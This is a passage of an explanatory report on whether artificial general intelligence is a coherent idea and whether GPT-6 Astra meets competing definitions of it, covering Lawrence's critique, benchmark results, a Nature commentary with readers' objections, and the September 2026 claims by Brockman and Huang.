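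Nguyen's argument depends on someone having verified the proofs, which has become harder. Scientific American reported in 2026 that journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. The olympiad's graders had a marking scheme and knew the answers in advance, but an editor who receives a proof of an open problem has neither. Riehl found in 2025 that chatbots were usually right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the cutting edge, where few people can spot a mistake. With formal proofs, editors could skip most of the line-by-line checking, but they would still need to confirm that the formal statement matched the theorem and that the authors had credited the people whose ideas the model used.

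## Whether AGI is a meaningful thing to claim

People who agree on what a model scored can still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they mean different things by the term. Neil Lawrence, whom Wilkins interviewed in September 2024, thinks the idea makes no sense. Lawrence is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, a post that DeepMind endowed but does not control, and was previously Amazon's director of machine learning. His book *The Atomic Human* sets out his view of what separates people from machines.

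The interview is poor evidence of what Wilkins thinks. Journalists choose guests for many reasons, including a new book, and Lawrence gave several interviews about his. In Koetsier's *AGI*, an episode of the podcast TechFirst, Lawrence called AGI "kind of nonsense", although his host had attended a conference on AGI a few months earlier. The title of Wilkins's piece may not be in his words either. The library entry for Wilkins prints it in quotation marks, as magazines often do when a headline quotes the guest. The questions Wilkins asked, the answers he challenged, or an opinion piece under his own name would be much better evidence.

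### Lawrence's argument

Lawrence starts from the premise that intelligence is fitted to circumstances and limits. People think fast but communicate slowly. He told Koetsier that computers exchange information about 300 million times faster than people, roughly the difference between the speed of light and walking pace. Phelan's *AI is not our enemy*, a 2025 interview for Monocle, gives 30 million, so the number is best treated as very rough. People make up for slow communication by guessing what others know and want. For example, a colleague who knows how you like your coffee can bring you one without asking. On this view, much of human intelligence is a way of coping with slow communication, a limit that computers don't have.

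His second premise is that strengths conflict. A vehicle that carries more is heavier and less aerodynamic, so it is slower. Lawrence sees a similar conflict between planning and improvising, because you have to choose your approach before you know how a task will turn out. Suppose a planner scores 90 on predictable tasks and 50 on unpredictable ones, while an improviser scores 70 on both. If a fraction p of the tasks are predictable, the planner averages 50 + 40p. That is more than 70 only when p is more than a half, so neither approach is better in all circumstances.

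Lawrence compares intelligence to transport. A bicycle suits someone who wants exercise on the way to work, and an SR-71 spy plane suits someone who wants to outrun Soviet missiles. Because no vehicle suits every journey, he concludes that trying to build an "artificial general vehicle" would be absurd, and that "artificial general intelligence" is just as absurd.

He accepts that intelligence has general principles, just as wheels, wings and engines appear in many vehicles. He agrees that machine learning would not exist as a field if nothing general could be learned, and he told Koetsier that large language models are "absolutely extraordinary". But he rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale, which he traces to the psychologist Charles Spearman and the eugenics of Francis Galton. That history is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the idea is false.

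### Broadly competent, or best at everything

Lawrence's trade-offs rule out a system that is best at everything, but most definitions of AGI don't require one. "General" can mean broadly competent. One person can cook, keep accounts, settle an argument and find the way around a strange town without being the best at any of them. In the example above, the planner and the improviser both pass on both kinds of task if 50 is good enough.

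The comparison with vehicles is also weaker for software. A flying car has to carry its wings along the road, whereas a program can call on a calculator or a chess engine only when it needs one. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that language models already use other programs to make up for their weaknesses. A computer can also plan and improvise in parallel and keep whichever attempt works. Lawrence's conflict remains when there is only one chance to act, or when the extra computing costs too much.

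Musser treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says the first large language models were general, though barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived on those grounds. Agüera y Arcas also told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superhuman intelligence.

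But Lawrence's question of what you want a vehicle for also applies to broad competence. Someone has to decide which tasks count and how well a system must do them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including performing many set tasks, being trainable for any task and coping with data unlike the training data. A model could easily do well on one of these and badly on another.

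Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want researchers to give up AGI as their guiding goal, but they do not call it absurd. They think the shared term hides a disagreement about what people want from AI. This is a better criticism than Lawrence's because his analogy only rules out a system that does everything perfectly, while the lack of agreed tasks and standards is a problem for anyone who announces that AGI has arrived.

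### Three definitions applied to Astra

Franzen's report on the launch of GPT-6 Astra, *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition would mean listing the work people do, weighting it by value and checking whether the system does it better without supervision. The available results fall well short of this. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from AGI Society, an organisation with its own AGI conference and journal, gives Astra's scores as 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Neither score measures the share of economically valuable work Astra can do, and without human scores they don't show whether it outperforms people.

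It is also unclear whether "work" includes physical jobs such as plumbing, which Astra cannot do without a robot. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the charter reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones. The definition also depends on prices. If software made a type of work almost free, that work would count for less in the total, even though the software's ability had not changed. Reports of OpenAI's definition also vary. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the company defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which leaves out autonomy and economic value.

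Chollet judges a system by how efficiently it learns new skills. Astra has a near-perfect best score on ARC-AGI-3 and usually needed fewer moves than the human baseline. By Chollet's measure, it does very well if we count only its experience inside each game, but much worse if we also count its training. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet, and would read far less than people do while learning much better. Training should count when the question is how well machines learn, but not when it is how quickly a finished model can pick up a new job.

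A 2025 proposal associated with the AI researchers Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio instead scores a system against a well-educated adult. GPT-5 reached about 57 per cent, according to AllMind's summary of *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* On this scale GPT-5 was clearly not AGI, but its score is weak evidence about Astra, which came out more than a year later.

A percentage can show partial progress that a yes-or-no definition would miss, but it can also obscure a serious gap. On a scale that gives ten abilities equal weight, a system that is perfect at five and useless at the other five scores 50 per cent. So does a system that is half as good as an adult at all ten, though an employer would find the two very different.

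Astra has therefore not been shown to be AGI under the charter. It is arguably AGI under Chollet's definition if we ignore its training. We can't rate Astra from that GPT-5 score. It is AGI under Agüera y Arcas's account, but so were models released years earlier.

### The case that AGI has arrived

The best argument that AGI already exists appeared in a commentary in Nature in early 2026, about seven months before Astra. It was written by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarises the commentary, and readers' comments on the post include some serious objections.

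Chen and his co-authors begin with a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say we can still recognise clear cases, such as that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. They add that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that no single test is decisive. By that standard, they argue, the evidence for language models is already stronger than what we accept for an individual person, because the models converse convincingly and perform at expert level in many fields.

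Much of the commentary answers objections to this view. One objection is that language models don't set their own goals. The four reply that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked, would still be intelligent. Another is that the models have no body, to which they reply that people would credit a disembodied alien talking by radio with intelligence. They also point out that people have false memories and assert them confidently, so a model's made-up answers don't rule out general intelligence. A further objection is that models need vast amounts of text, and they respond that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

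The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments that behaviour is not enough to establish intelligence. An enormous look-up table could give a sensible reply to every typed message, but nobody would call it intelligent. When a person answers well, we infer intelligence partly because we know that people's minds work roughly like our own, and we lack that knowledge about a language model. Maudlin's point is sound as an account of intelligence, and contamination is a practical example of it, since we can infer little from a memorised answer about how a model will do on a new question. But the point matters less if AGI is defined by the tasks a system can do. A company that wants its accounts done need not care whether the software is really intelligent, as long as it can also handle accounts it has never seen.

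Another commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out that the commentary defines AGI by the tasks that humans can do, then dismisses the demand for physical skills as biased towards humans. It can't do both without explaining why moving about in the world is not one of the relevant tasks. Will Conner thought the reply about goals was too short, because general intelligence might require a system to form new goals when circumstances change. The oracle example shows that something can be intelligent without goals of its own, but not that it can be generally intelligent without them.

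The reply about mistakes is even weaker. The commenter nikolasdi noted that philosophy professors can usually say which of their answers are shaky, and argued that a language model's errors are unpredictable. People can work around a colleague's ignorance if the colleague admits to it. David Duffy answered that some neurological conditions make people confabulate without taking away their general intelligence. That is a reasonable defence of using the word "intelligence" for language models, but most employers would not let such a person work unsupervised.

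In their commentary, Chen and his co-authors do not answer Lawrence. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher, quoted a passage in which they mention the view that general intelligence does not exist even in humans. They call it "coherent and philosophically interesting" but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. Lawrence's view is close to this one. He told Koetsier that people have a diversity of intelligences and that no single one beats the rest. Still, if we accept the co-authors' definition and limit it to tasks that need no body, their conclusion is reasonable, and the models released since then have strengthened it.

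### The September 2026 statements

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company was not officially calling the model AGI.

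Brockman was also vague about which model had reached AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. At the briefing, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it did under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. That seems a little harsh, since Brockman openly admitted that the term was unclear, but no one can test a claim to have reached a "spiritual concept".

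Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was much less guarded, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that Huang credited Astra with the achievement and noted that it was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Huang was agreeing with the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, so both men's companies had supplied OpenAI (The Next Web, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reported that Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved. If he was right then, Astra cannot have been the model that achieved it.

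Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the research and consulting firm Forrester. Forrester agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but accused Marcus of raising his standard for AGI, because he had helped to develop a definition and then pointed to ten tasks from a bet, several of which looked more like tests of superintelligence. According to the AGI Society, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had specified that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's criticism is fair if ordinary adults would fail most of those tasks. But Marcus's complaint about Huang does not depend on the tasks, because Huang had offered no definition.

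In its assessment of 10 September, the AGI Society made the same complaint about both men, that neither had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It also found that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. It then assessed Astra against many proposed tests, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. For that test it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and it noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on some other proposed parts of general intelligence.

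The assessment also warned against crediting one system with another's work. A stronger, unreleased OpenAI model produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The proof is excellent evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof alone.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published on 8 October, reported other objections from some outside evaluators, who argued that Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation and that opaque testing hid how reliable the model was. The first objection does not apply to its best ARC-AGI-3 score, because the software used to get that score gave the model no advice about the games. The objection about reliability is harder to dismiss. Ben Goertzel, who championed AGI research when it was unfashionable and had been using Astra,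 told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. One expert's experience can't settle the question, but his use of Astra was closer to ordinary work than ARC-AGI-3's grid-based games are.

The available record of Wilkins's work contains no article on the September statements. He may well have written about them, since the record is a handful of catalogue entries, profiles and posts, none later than December 2025.
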